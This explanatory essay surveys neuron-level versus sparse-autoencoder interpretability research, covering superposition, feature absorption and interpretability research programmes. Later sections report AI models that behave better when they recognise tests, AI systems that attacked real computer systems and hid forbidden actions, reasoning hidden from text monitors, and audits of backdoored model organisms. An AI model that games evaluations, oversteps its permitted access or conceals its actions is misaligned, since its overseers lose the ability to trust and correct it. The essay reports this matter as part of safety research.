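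So the number of facts is weak evidence of whether neurons are clean. In the country example, the France neuron can help with 20 facts because the facts have a structure. Strangers' telephone numbers have no such structure, and the random scheme may suit them better. A trained model could well use both schemes. Shone and Dunlap's results on fact recall support the readable arrangement for the facts they traced, but don't rule out the random scheme for more arbitrary facts.

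The country example also shows that whether a layer computes in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. The layer does if every fact is a feature, because its 220 neurons then compute 4,000 features, but it doesn't if the features are countries and kinds of question. Linsefors thinks superposition isn't a very useful concept in practice, and this ambiguity is a good reason to agree.

### Which kind of superposition trained models show

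*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) presents some of the best-known evidence from trained models. It distinguishes weak superposition, in which a model represents only the most frequent features without interference, from strong superposition, in which it represents all of them and they overlap. When many directions share a space, their average squared overlap is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. In the paper's toy model with strong superposition, the loss is therefore inversely proportional to the model's width, almost regardless of how frequent each feature is.

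Liu and colleagues found that four families of open language models are in the strong regime and match these predictions. But the width in these predictions is that of the residual stream, the space in which the model represents features, and Liu and colleagues use the term "representation superposition". The link between width and loss also couldn't show that neurons are shared, because wider models usually have more neurons too. The whole result is therefore compatible with Linsefors's view.

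Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* changed the nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP blocks, which made many more neurons easy to understand in blind tests, with little or no loss in performance. But it also found some evidence that the clearer neurons were hiding other features and making those even harder to interpret. This could happen if a neuron's strong activations concern one subject while its weak ones carry fragments of others. Current models can't rely very heavily on these weak activations for ordinary text, since Tigges and colleagues removed most of them with only a small rise in loss.

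The best evidence that features share neurons is the set of two-word phrases that Gurnee and colleagues studied in the early layers of Pythia. Recognising "social security" requires an AND, because the layer must detect both "social" and "security" right after it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron. Since these pairs hardly interfere with each other, sharing neurons helps most and does the least harm in early layers, and Linsefors's argument from noise is weakest there. Her view fits the middle layers much better, where neurons appear to be dedicated to single features, so the answer may differ from layer to layer.

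### If only the stream is crowded

If superposition were confined to the stream, researchers could read the neurons but would still have trouble reading the connections between them. In Qwen3-32B, an earlier neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input weights would overlap slightly even if their directions were random. Most of these overlaps would be tiny, but among 1.32 trillion pairs, about 750,000 would be more than five times the typical size. Turner and colleagues report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens.

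This mixing matters much less for explaining one particular output. Researchers can record every neuron's activation instead of decoding it from the stream, then calculate how much each neuron added to a later neuron's input. The calculation includes any interference. Mixing is a more serious problem for predicting from the weights what a model would do with text it has never seen, because there are no recorded activations to show which connections matter.

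The stream also can't keep all the neurons' signals separate. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest dense Qwen3 model in the study needs about 187,000 neurons per token, but its stream has 5,120 coordinates, and packed storage works only if there are far fewer active signals than dimensions. So a later neuron usually can't isolate one earlier neuron's signal, and presumably responds to what whole groups of neurons add in the same direction. Even if every neuron has a clear label, someone still has to work out what information those groups jointly pass to the next layer.

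## Do learned features make better units than neurons?

The residual stream has no neurons, so describing its contents requires another unit. Many researchers also wanted a replacement for neurons themselves. If neurons are opaque because training packs several features into each one, separating those features should give units that are clearer than neurons and at least as faithful to what the model computes. Since 2023, researchers have tested this prediction mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

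### Rewriting activations as a short sum

An SAE is a small network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers train it on a model's recorded activations and leave the model itself alone. Each hidden unit is a learned feature with its own direction $d_i$. Given a vector of activations $x$, the SAE calculates how strongly each feature is present, then rebuilds the vector from the features' directions:

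$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises every active feature, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from only a few of them. Without the length $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could reduce this second penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. A popular variant, TopK, replaces the second penalty with a fixed rule that keeps only the $k$ strongest features. A transcoder is a similar network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it imitates a computation instead of rebuilding one set of activations.

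The loss doesn't reward features for being meaningful or for being used by the model. Researchers hope that a model's real features are rare enough that the shortest accurate description is also the true one.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. A rater who didn't know which units were neurons scored samples from across the full range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 out of 14 for samples from features and 0 for samples from neurons. The rater was one of the paper's authors, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

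One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the model's training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fired. The neuron that correlated most closely with this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda studied another one-layer model and found that a single neuron could account for only 4 percent of features. Another 4 percent needed two to ten neurons, and the rest were spread over more than ten.

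These results are strong evidence that the neurons of very small models are poor units. But 512 neurons are far too few for all of written language. The ratings also weighted weak and strong activations equally, whereas the 2026 studies focus on strong activations.

The same team had tried to avoid packing by training models in which neurons usually fired alone, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The team explains this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model has to split its prediction evenly among three tokens in the others, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Sharing the neuron therefore gives a lower loss even though nothing is in superposition. Any two contexts make an equally good pair in this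 example, but if two of them had the same correct token, pairing those two would cut the loss to about 0.35. So a shortage of neurons can favour grouping contexts that need similar predictions, much as Cammarata describes.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then showed that SAEs also work on a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

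Another feature fired on bugs in three programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning it up made the model report an error in correct code, and turning it down made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there. The SAE isn't trained on the model's outputs, so it can't learn a feature's effects directly. Effects that match a feature's description are therefore independent support for that description.

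Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on an automated test of interpretability. For 82 percent of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. This is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems, because a neuron that is easy to describe can still correlate weakly with a feature. Suppose one neuron fires on every famous bridge, and so fires 20 times as often as the Golden Gate feature, including every time that feature fires. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is only about 0.22.

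### What the reconstruction leaves out

Clear features are useful for explaining a model only if together they account for what it does. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the residual stream, so the features miss up to 35 percent. Researchers test how much the missing part matters by replacing the stream with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the model's loss.

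The usual way of reporting the result makes the reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2 with the reconstruction, and to 12 with the whole stream set to zero. The SAE is then said to "recover" 98 percent of the loss. But a model with its stream zeroed can hardly predict anything, so most reconstructions look good by comparison. For a large model, lowering the loss by 0.2 can easily take ten times as much training.

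Bushnaq therefore prefers to ask how much computing it would take to train a model that predicts as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). With that SAE's reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing. Bushnaq guessed that for most other SAEs the figure would be between 1 and 10 percent of the original model's training computing, or worse. These figures are for a single layer, and tracing a circuit may require reconstructions in several layers at once.

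Larger dictionaries help, but perhaps not enough. According to *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, their error falls towards a constant above zero as the number of features grows. Dictionaries also miss rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion working features, and suspect that finding every feature with current methods would take far more computing than training the model did.

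Neurons have no such gap, because an MLP block's neurons together account for all of the block's output, even if a researcher describes some of them badly.

### Splitting and absorption

When Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary of 512 features, one feature covered base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three covered it: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Similarly, a San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting. It is harmless if a larger dictionary only describes the same things in more detail, but it means that the researcher's choice of dictionary size partly determines what counts as one feature.

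Absorption is worse, because it makes a feature's description false on inputs that are hard to predict. Suppose a model represents the token "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "starts with L" and one for lions. An SAE with a separate feature for each incurs a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It can reconstruct the same sum equally well with a single lion feature that points along it, for a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the "starts with L" feature ends up firing on most words that start with L, but not on "lion".

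*A is for Absorption* (2024) found that in SAEs for Google's Gemma models, a first-letter feature sometimes failed to fire while a more specific feature carried the information and influenced the model's answer. Adjusting the SAEs' settings reduced the problem but didn't remove it. No SAE in the study identified first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples.

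*Tree SAE* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers use such a probe to find the direction for a letter, pick the SAE features that best detect that letter, and count the words on which those features fail. This works because anyone can check what letter a word starts with. Researchers have no comparable set of correct answers for deception, and a deception feature might fail on exactly the kinds of deception that have their own features.

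### Different dictionaries from the same data

If SAEs uncovered a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. They matched each SAE's features to the other's as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of them, and SAEs with 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent.

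Features that appeared in only one SAE were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored about 0.87 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. So a convincing explanation doesn't show that a second run would find the feature again. SAEs agreed less when they were larger and more when they were trained longer. Agreement was also higher for the older kind of SAE, which penalizes feature activation instead of fixing the number of active features.

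The features that vary between training runs are mostly the ones that matter least, at least for predicting ordinary text. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. An average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs, but most features recurred either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones fired less often and more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

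A trained model's neurons are fixed, but training the model again can produce different ones. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer transformer from different starting points. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its best match in the other copy was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. On this test, features seem to depend more on the language and less on the particular training run than neurons do.

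### Scores that random parts nearly match

SAE features score well for interpretability, but so do features from untrained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. In many settings, automated explanations of the features from these randomized models scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially for larger models.

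The features themselves differed, though. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. A feature that fires only on the word "file" is easy to explain, so it gets a high score whether or not the network has learned anything. The usual scores therefore didn't reflect the effects of learning that the SAEs did pick up.

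In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test, with trained models and partly random SAEs. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

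This result is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A feature that starts out perpendicular to a true direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, which may be enough to do well on these tests. So the tests are too lenient to show that an SAE has found the right directions, but the near tie doesn't prove that it has found nothing.

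The same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, the fourth kind, recovered 43 percent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another popular kind recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The activations contained the information needed to recover the features, but most of the SAEs reconstructed the activations in another way.

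Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind that SAEs also underperformed on downstream tasks, meaning practical jobs that people would want interpretability to do. The first-letter task is a simple example of how this can happen, since a probe trained only for that task beat every SAE. These results don't favour neurons, though, because the neurons that Shone and Dunlap picked out to detect harmful text also usually did worse than trained classifiers.

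### Comparing the units directly

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to clearly favor SAEs. It measured how differently each unit responds to different categories, such as world, sports, business and science news. A unit scores 0 if its activations are distributed in the same way for every category, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, the average score on the news texts was 0.366 for the model's own units, 0.650 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.709 for one with 65,000.

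The SAEs also made it easier to remove one category while leaving the others alone. They did better than the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons when the researchers weakened only the activations typical of the target category, but in only 19 of 40 when the researchers switched whole units off.

But the study's "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, not neurons in an MLP block. The score also favours rare features, because any unit that fires for only one category gets a perfect score of 1, even if it fires on just one text. The study shows that SAE features are better than the stream's coordinates, which hardly anyone doubts, but it doesn't compare them with MLP neurons.

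Another approach keeps the neurons and looks for groups of them that fire together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, put an MLP block's activations on many tokens into a table $A$ and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons, and $Y$ gives the strength of each group at each token. The strengths can't be negative, so a token's activations are a sum of groups, with none subtracted. The method also keeps only the largest weights in each group.

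These groups detected concepts about as well as public SAEs and were better at steering the model's text towards a concept. The comparison isn't quite even, since the researchers compared 100 groups per layer with 100 features drawn at random from far larger dictionaries, and a broad group may be easier to steer with than a narrow feature. They also never tried more than a few hundred groups. Still, suitable combinations of a layer's own neurons can compete with directions learned from scratch. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of SAE features for verb agreement were no smaller than circuits of neurons once they used a better way of ranking them.

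In GPT-2, the groups of neurons for the seven days of the week shared a core but had little in common with unrelated groups. Strengthening the core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening the neurons that belonged to only one day raised that day's score and lowered nearly all the others. Counting features would make a core neuron polysemantic, since it takes part in seven, but "day of the week" describes it well.

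### Features that are not single directions

SAEs, and most arguments about packing, assume that a feature is a direction and can only be more or less present. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Engels and colleagues (2024) that suggests some features don't fit this description. The best-known example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions. With Monday on the right and the days evenly spaced, the coordinates are:

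| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Vertical | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

The circle is useful because "two days later" is the same operation for every day, a turn of about 103 degrees. A model that stored the days as seven unrelated directions would need a separate rule for each day.

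A neuron aligned with the horizontal axis would have one pole for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday and another that fires most strongly on Thursday and Friday. Each pole can be described briefly and accurately, but neither description shows that the days form a circle. Someone would have to study this neuron together with one for the vertical axis to see how the model counts days. An SAE could learn one feature for each day, which would look tidier but hide the circle just as well. It could also learn fewer features in different positions, and the data don't determine which choice is right.

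This may partly explain why dictionaries differ between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely recur individually but together span much the same region of the stream in every run. They cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue from geometry that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of SAE features. But the region in GPT-2 took up roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, or hundreds of them, which is far too many for a single circle. It could contain many small shapes, or the differences could have some other cause.

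The neuron groups for days of the week show slight signs of circular order. In Shafran and colleagues' figures, strengthening the neurons exclusive to one day lowers the two neighbouring days by an average of 1.2 and the other four by about 1.8. This could be chance, since there are only seven groups from one model. But it suggests that "a core plus something for each day" and "a circle" may each partly describe the same arrangement.

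### What the failures are evidence of

Most SAEs failed on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, even though those data contained 32 packed features per dimension. An SAE can fail on a real model for the same reasons, however much the model packs, so its failure doesn't show that there was nothing to unpack. Success doesn't prove packing either. An SAE with millions of features will divide a model's activations into millions of pieces whether or not the model has that many features, because it can always split features further.

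Most of the failures seem to come from the tool. Absorption follows from the penalty on active features, and rare concepts are missed because they contribute little to the average error. TopK's success with equally common features shows that one design can find what another misses, so better designs may well reduce these problems. They won't remove all the variation between runs, though, because where a model uses a plane instead of a line, many pairs of directions describe the plane equally well, and more training can't single out one. Many features do recur in nearly every run, so the lack of a unique set of units probably affects only part of what a model represents.

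The best unit also depends on the question. Anthropic was still using SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour in June 2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trained one on the average of the stream over a whole turn of conversation. In one test, a model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77 percent of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time using the averaged features and 95 percent using the ordinary ones.

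Learned features are the better choice for the residual stream, despite their faults, because the stream's coordinates mean so little. For MLP blocks, the clearest results favoring features over neurons date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could run experiments on each neuron and before researchers routinely separated each neuron's two poles. A fairer comparison would have the same agents describe the neurons of a current model and the features of a transcoder trained on the same layers, then measure how much of the damage from ablation each set of descriptions can repair. The transcoder would start at a disadvantage, since its own errors would count against it even if every description were perfect.

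## What each view implies for interpretability research

If neurons are legible, researchers did not need to spend years training sparse autoencoders on MLP blocks, whereas if neurons are opaque, describing them by the million is unnecessary. Research groups have had to choose a programme without knowing which view is true, and two of the best-known teams have turned to work that depends much less on the answer.

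### Reading every neuron

Cammarata proposes studying a legible network directly, using ordinary experimental science. Researchers look at its neurons and circuits, follow data through them, and have AI agents run experiments to test each explanation.

A leading AI company could easily afford to describe all 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B. At the 4.6 cents per neuron that Choi and colleagues paid in 2024, this would cost about $75,000. Agents that design their own experiments presumably cost more, but even at $2 for each of a neuron's two poles (its positive and negative activations), the total would be about $6.6 million.

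Agents suit this work because it splits into millions of small jobs with checkable results. For example, researchers can check an agent's prediction of a neuron's activation on a new text by running the model. But the check covers only the texts tested, and nobody can read millions of descriptions to find any mistakes it missed.

The *Neuron Persona Library* experiment shows how easily a study can cover more than people check. It collected 1,891,603 replies from Qwen3-8B, counting retries, and used another AI model to label them, but no human has checked the labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the same prompt ran in a different batch. The clearest results were more stable, since 536 of 580 personas reappeared in the library's reruns.

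Descriptions are also only the first step. Arora and colleagues built an automated pipeline for tracing circuits of neurons, but each circuit explains one behaviour. Based on inneratom-ai's counts, a full account of a single token seems to take more neurons in a larger model. A person can't follow a circuit of 10,000 neurons and would have to rely on an agent's summary, which is much harder to test than a prediction of one activation.

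### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

Descriptions of neurons are worth producing only if people can use them, and Shone and Dunlap tested whether they can in the second part of their study. Most tools for detecting or changing what a model does need training. Shone and Dunlap instead used existing neurons in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their top passages, descriptions and J-lens readings. Shone and Dunlap then used a chosen neuron's activation as a detector and its output vector as a steering vector.

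The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered models about as well as trained methods. This difference makes sense because a classifier can add up weak evidence from thousands of neurons, while a detector built from a few neurons ignores most of that evidence. Steering needs only one direction that pushes the model the right way, and each neuron has a direction that the model already uses.

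These tools are not strictly untrained, since someone first has to produce the descriptions and fit the lens, but researchers do this work once per model, not once per task. The lens is also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) sorted activations into clusters, fitted a separate matrix to each cluster, and combined the matrices with weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so others can use it to choose neurons without changing anything else.

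The most useful application may be auditing finetuned models, which developers have trained further on narrower data. Finetuning starts from the original weights, so every neuron has a counterpart in the original model, and an auditor can compare the two. Shone and Dunlap did this with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors, behaviours that only a particular cue triggers. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

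Researchers found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If so, descriptions written for the original model should still mostly apply, and an auditor can concentrate on what changed. Examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of the methods worked from the weights, which is an advantage with backdoors because nobody can search all possible prompts for the cue that triggers one.

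The method needs a clean original for comparison, and none exists if the model acquired its flaw during its original training. Commercial models also go through much broader finetuning than model organisms do, which probably changes many more neurons for harmless reasons.

Shone and Dunlap also found a clue in neurons to how unlearning methods hide hazardous knowledge. The methods whose effects extended beyond their training text appeared to work somewhat like backdoors. That would explain why the knowledge survives, because a backdoor changes the model's behavior when a particular cue is present and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

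### Making the parts clearer

Researchers who think the components are opaque can decompose them after training or train networks to have clearer components. Far more work has gone into the first approach, mostly with SAEs and more recently with parameter decomposition. In the July 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem, followed by how to turn millions of understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole model. He thought SAEs had made very significant progress on superposition.

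Olah also thought that dictionaries might be missing most of a model's features. A dictionary with 13 million features included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and small coffee shops. He estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion. He called the missing features a kind of dark matter, and thought that those rarer than some limit might be effectively impossible to find.

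That estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead combine features for the street, the neighbourhood and the type of business, much as 220 neurons could store 4,000 facts about countries. Some of the dark matter may therefore not exist, but researchers can't determine how much from an SAE's reconstruction error.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studied SAEs for much of 2024, reached a harsher conclusion about them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall that they measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an SAE reconstructed activations, and in the first six months learned little about whether SAEs gave an interpretable account of a model. They had expected classifiers built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still thinks SAEs are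 good for finding things nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them.

The other option is to change the model. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), or SoLU, made neurons in the same layer compete by replacing the usual nonlinearity with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, giving disproportionately large shares to the largest numbers. If each neuron's input is multiplied by its share, inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, but if all three inputs are 4, each becomes about 1.33. A signal on one neuron gets through almost intact, while a signal spread over several shrinks, which should make training less likely to spread features across neurons.

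To test this, the researchers took 60 neurons from each of five ordinary models and each of their SoLU counterparts, the largest with 50 billion parameters. They looked at text on which each neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 35 percent of the ordinary neurons and 60 percent of the SoLU neurons. The 35 percent is far above the counts from 2023 because the researchers only had to form a hypothesis, not use it to predict anything.

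With no other changes, a SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, removed nearly all of this loss in performance, but it may also have allowed the model to pack several features into the same neurons again. When no single neuron dominates, normalisation can make small, spread-out activations large, which may be how some features stayed hidden.

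The researchers took the loss of performance as evidence of superposition. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because SoLU also penalises neurons that each represent a single concept but need to fire together. For example, a network with one neuron for France and another for capital cities needs both to fire to answer "Paris", but SoLU shrinks their activations when they fire together.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers go further and restrict the connections. Researchers train a new model with most of its weights forced to zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares the results with a well-known circuit found in an existing model in 2022. That circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and didn't explain the MLP blocks. In the weight-sparse models,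 about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

These circuits also passed a harder test than the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues. The OpenAI researchers set everything outside a circuit to its average over all kinds of training text rather than over similar sentences, so the averages couldn't supply the grammar or the subject. Removing most of the weights makes it possible to find clear mechanisms, but it doesn't make the whole model clear. Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from these models are generally much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits.

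Loss of capability confines the method to small models. If only one weight in 1,000 can differ from zero, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17,000 usable weights instead of 17 million. The model can store much less, and it runs little faster on ordinary hardware, which multiplies by the zeros anyway. Gao concedes that the approach can't scale to frontier models (the most capable ones), and Nanda and colleagues see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough to reach that scale.

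Gao has more modest hopes, such as a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, which might reveal patterns that recur in larger models. Researchers might also tie a sparse model to part of an existing one to explain what the larger model does on a narrow range of text. If neurons in existing models are already clean, researchers could get much of the benefit on a frontier model without training a weaker, sparse one, though they would still have to deal with the frontier model's dense connections.

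### Studying the model at a higher level

Researchers who doubt that understanding a network's components will add up to understanding the whole can start from the behaviour they want to explain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team officially adopted this approach in December 2025, replacing its goal of complete reverse-engineering with what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Each project starts with a problem that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. The researchers then choose a task on today's models that would show progress on that problem, and try the simplest methods first.

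Their main example comes from Anthropic. On the company's usual alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. The researchers understood very little of how the model worked, but they still found a problem that the ordinary tests had missed.

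Nanda and colleagues say that progress on reverse-engineering, including their own, disappointed them. Of the obstacles they list, only superposition, especially when a feature is spread over several layers, concerns components that are hard to understand individually. Another obstacle is self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers switch one off, so the experiment understates what that component does. The errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also show no sign of disappearing.

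They also point out that important behaviours now unfold over long chains of reasoning, several turns of conversation and calls to outside tools, whereas a circuit explains how a model chose one token. An agent might write 10,000 tokens during a task, and even if 200 neurons explained each choice, the full explanation would contain two million neuron activations. Most would be irrelevant to why the agent did something wrong, and finding the relevant ones requires an idea of what to look for.

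Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to help AI safety now or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only a model's text may miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

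Such questions call for a readable account of a model's internal state at a particular moment, and the team now has tools that write one. The best documented is the natural language autoencoder, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation vector $h$ from the residual stream and writes a short description $z$. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the first copy by

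$$-\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector, so a description earns more if it contains what the second copy needs.

This reward does not require the text to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of the text that precedes each activation. After this step, the copies explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained roughly as much, though the models and layers differ.

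The first copy does more than summarise the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a poem after a line ending in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, so the description captured some, but not all, of a plan that influenced the model.

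The tool also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In a separate test, agents with the tool were better than agents without it at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, and they could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misbehavior.

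These descriptions also include made-up details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They can't directly check claims about what a model believes. For example, they could only show that claims that a model believes it is being tested are more common in tests than in real use, and become rarer when the tests look more realistic. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

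### Components or urgency

Both teams could have changed their research direction without changing their views about neurons. Nanda and colleagues base their approach on two beliefs, that the priority is for AGI to go well and that work should produce useful results within about ten years. They think either belief alone is enough to motivate part of the approach. They would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, but they particularly value work that produces useful results in two to five years, in case AGI comes sooner.

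Nanda is also pessimistic about the science. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. The DeepMind team made its announcement almost a year before Cammarata's essay, so it didn't have the new evidence about neurons. But legible neurons would remove only part of one obstacle on the team's list, and Nanda's cool response to the essay suggests that he would have made the same choice with that evidence.

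It is even clearer that Anthropic's new priorities don't depend on which of the three views is right. Shone and Dunlap, in the company's own fellowship programme, published their argument for legible neurons only ten days before Lindsey announced the change. Lindsey first cites recent incidents and hidden reasoning, which would be equally strong reasons if every neuron were legible. The difficulty of explaining a whole model also played a part, but it is compatible with all three views.

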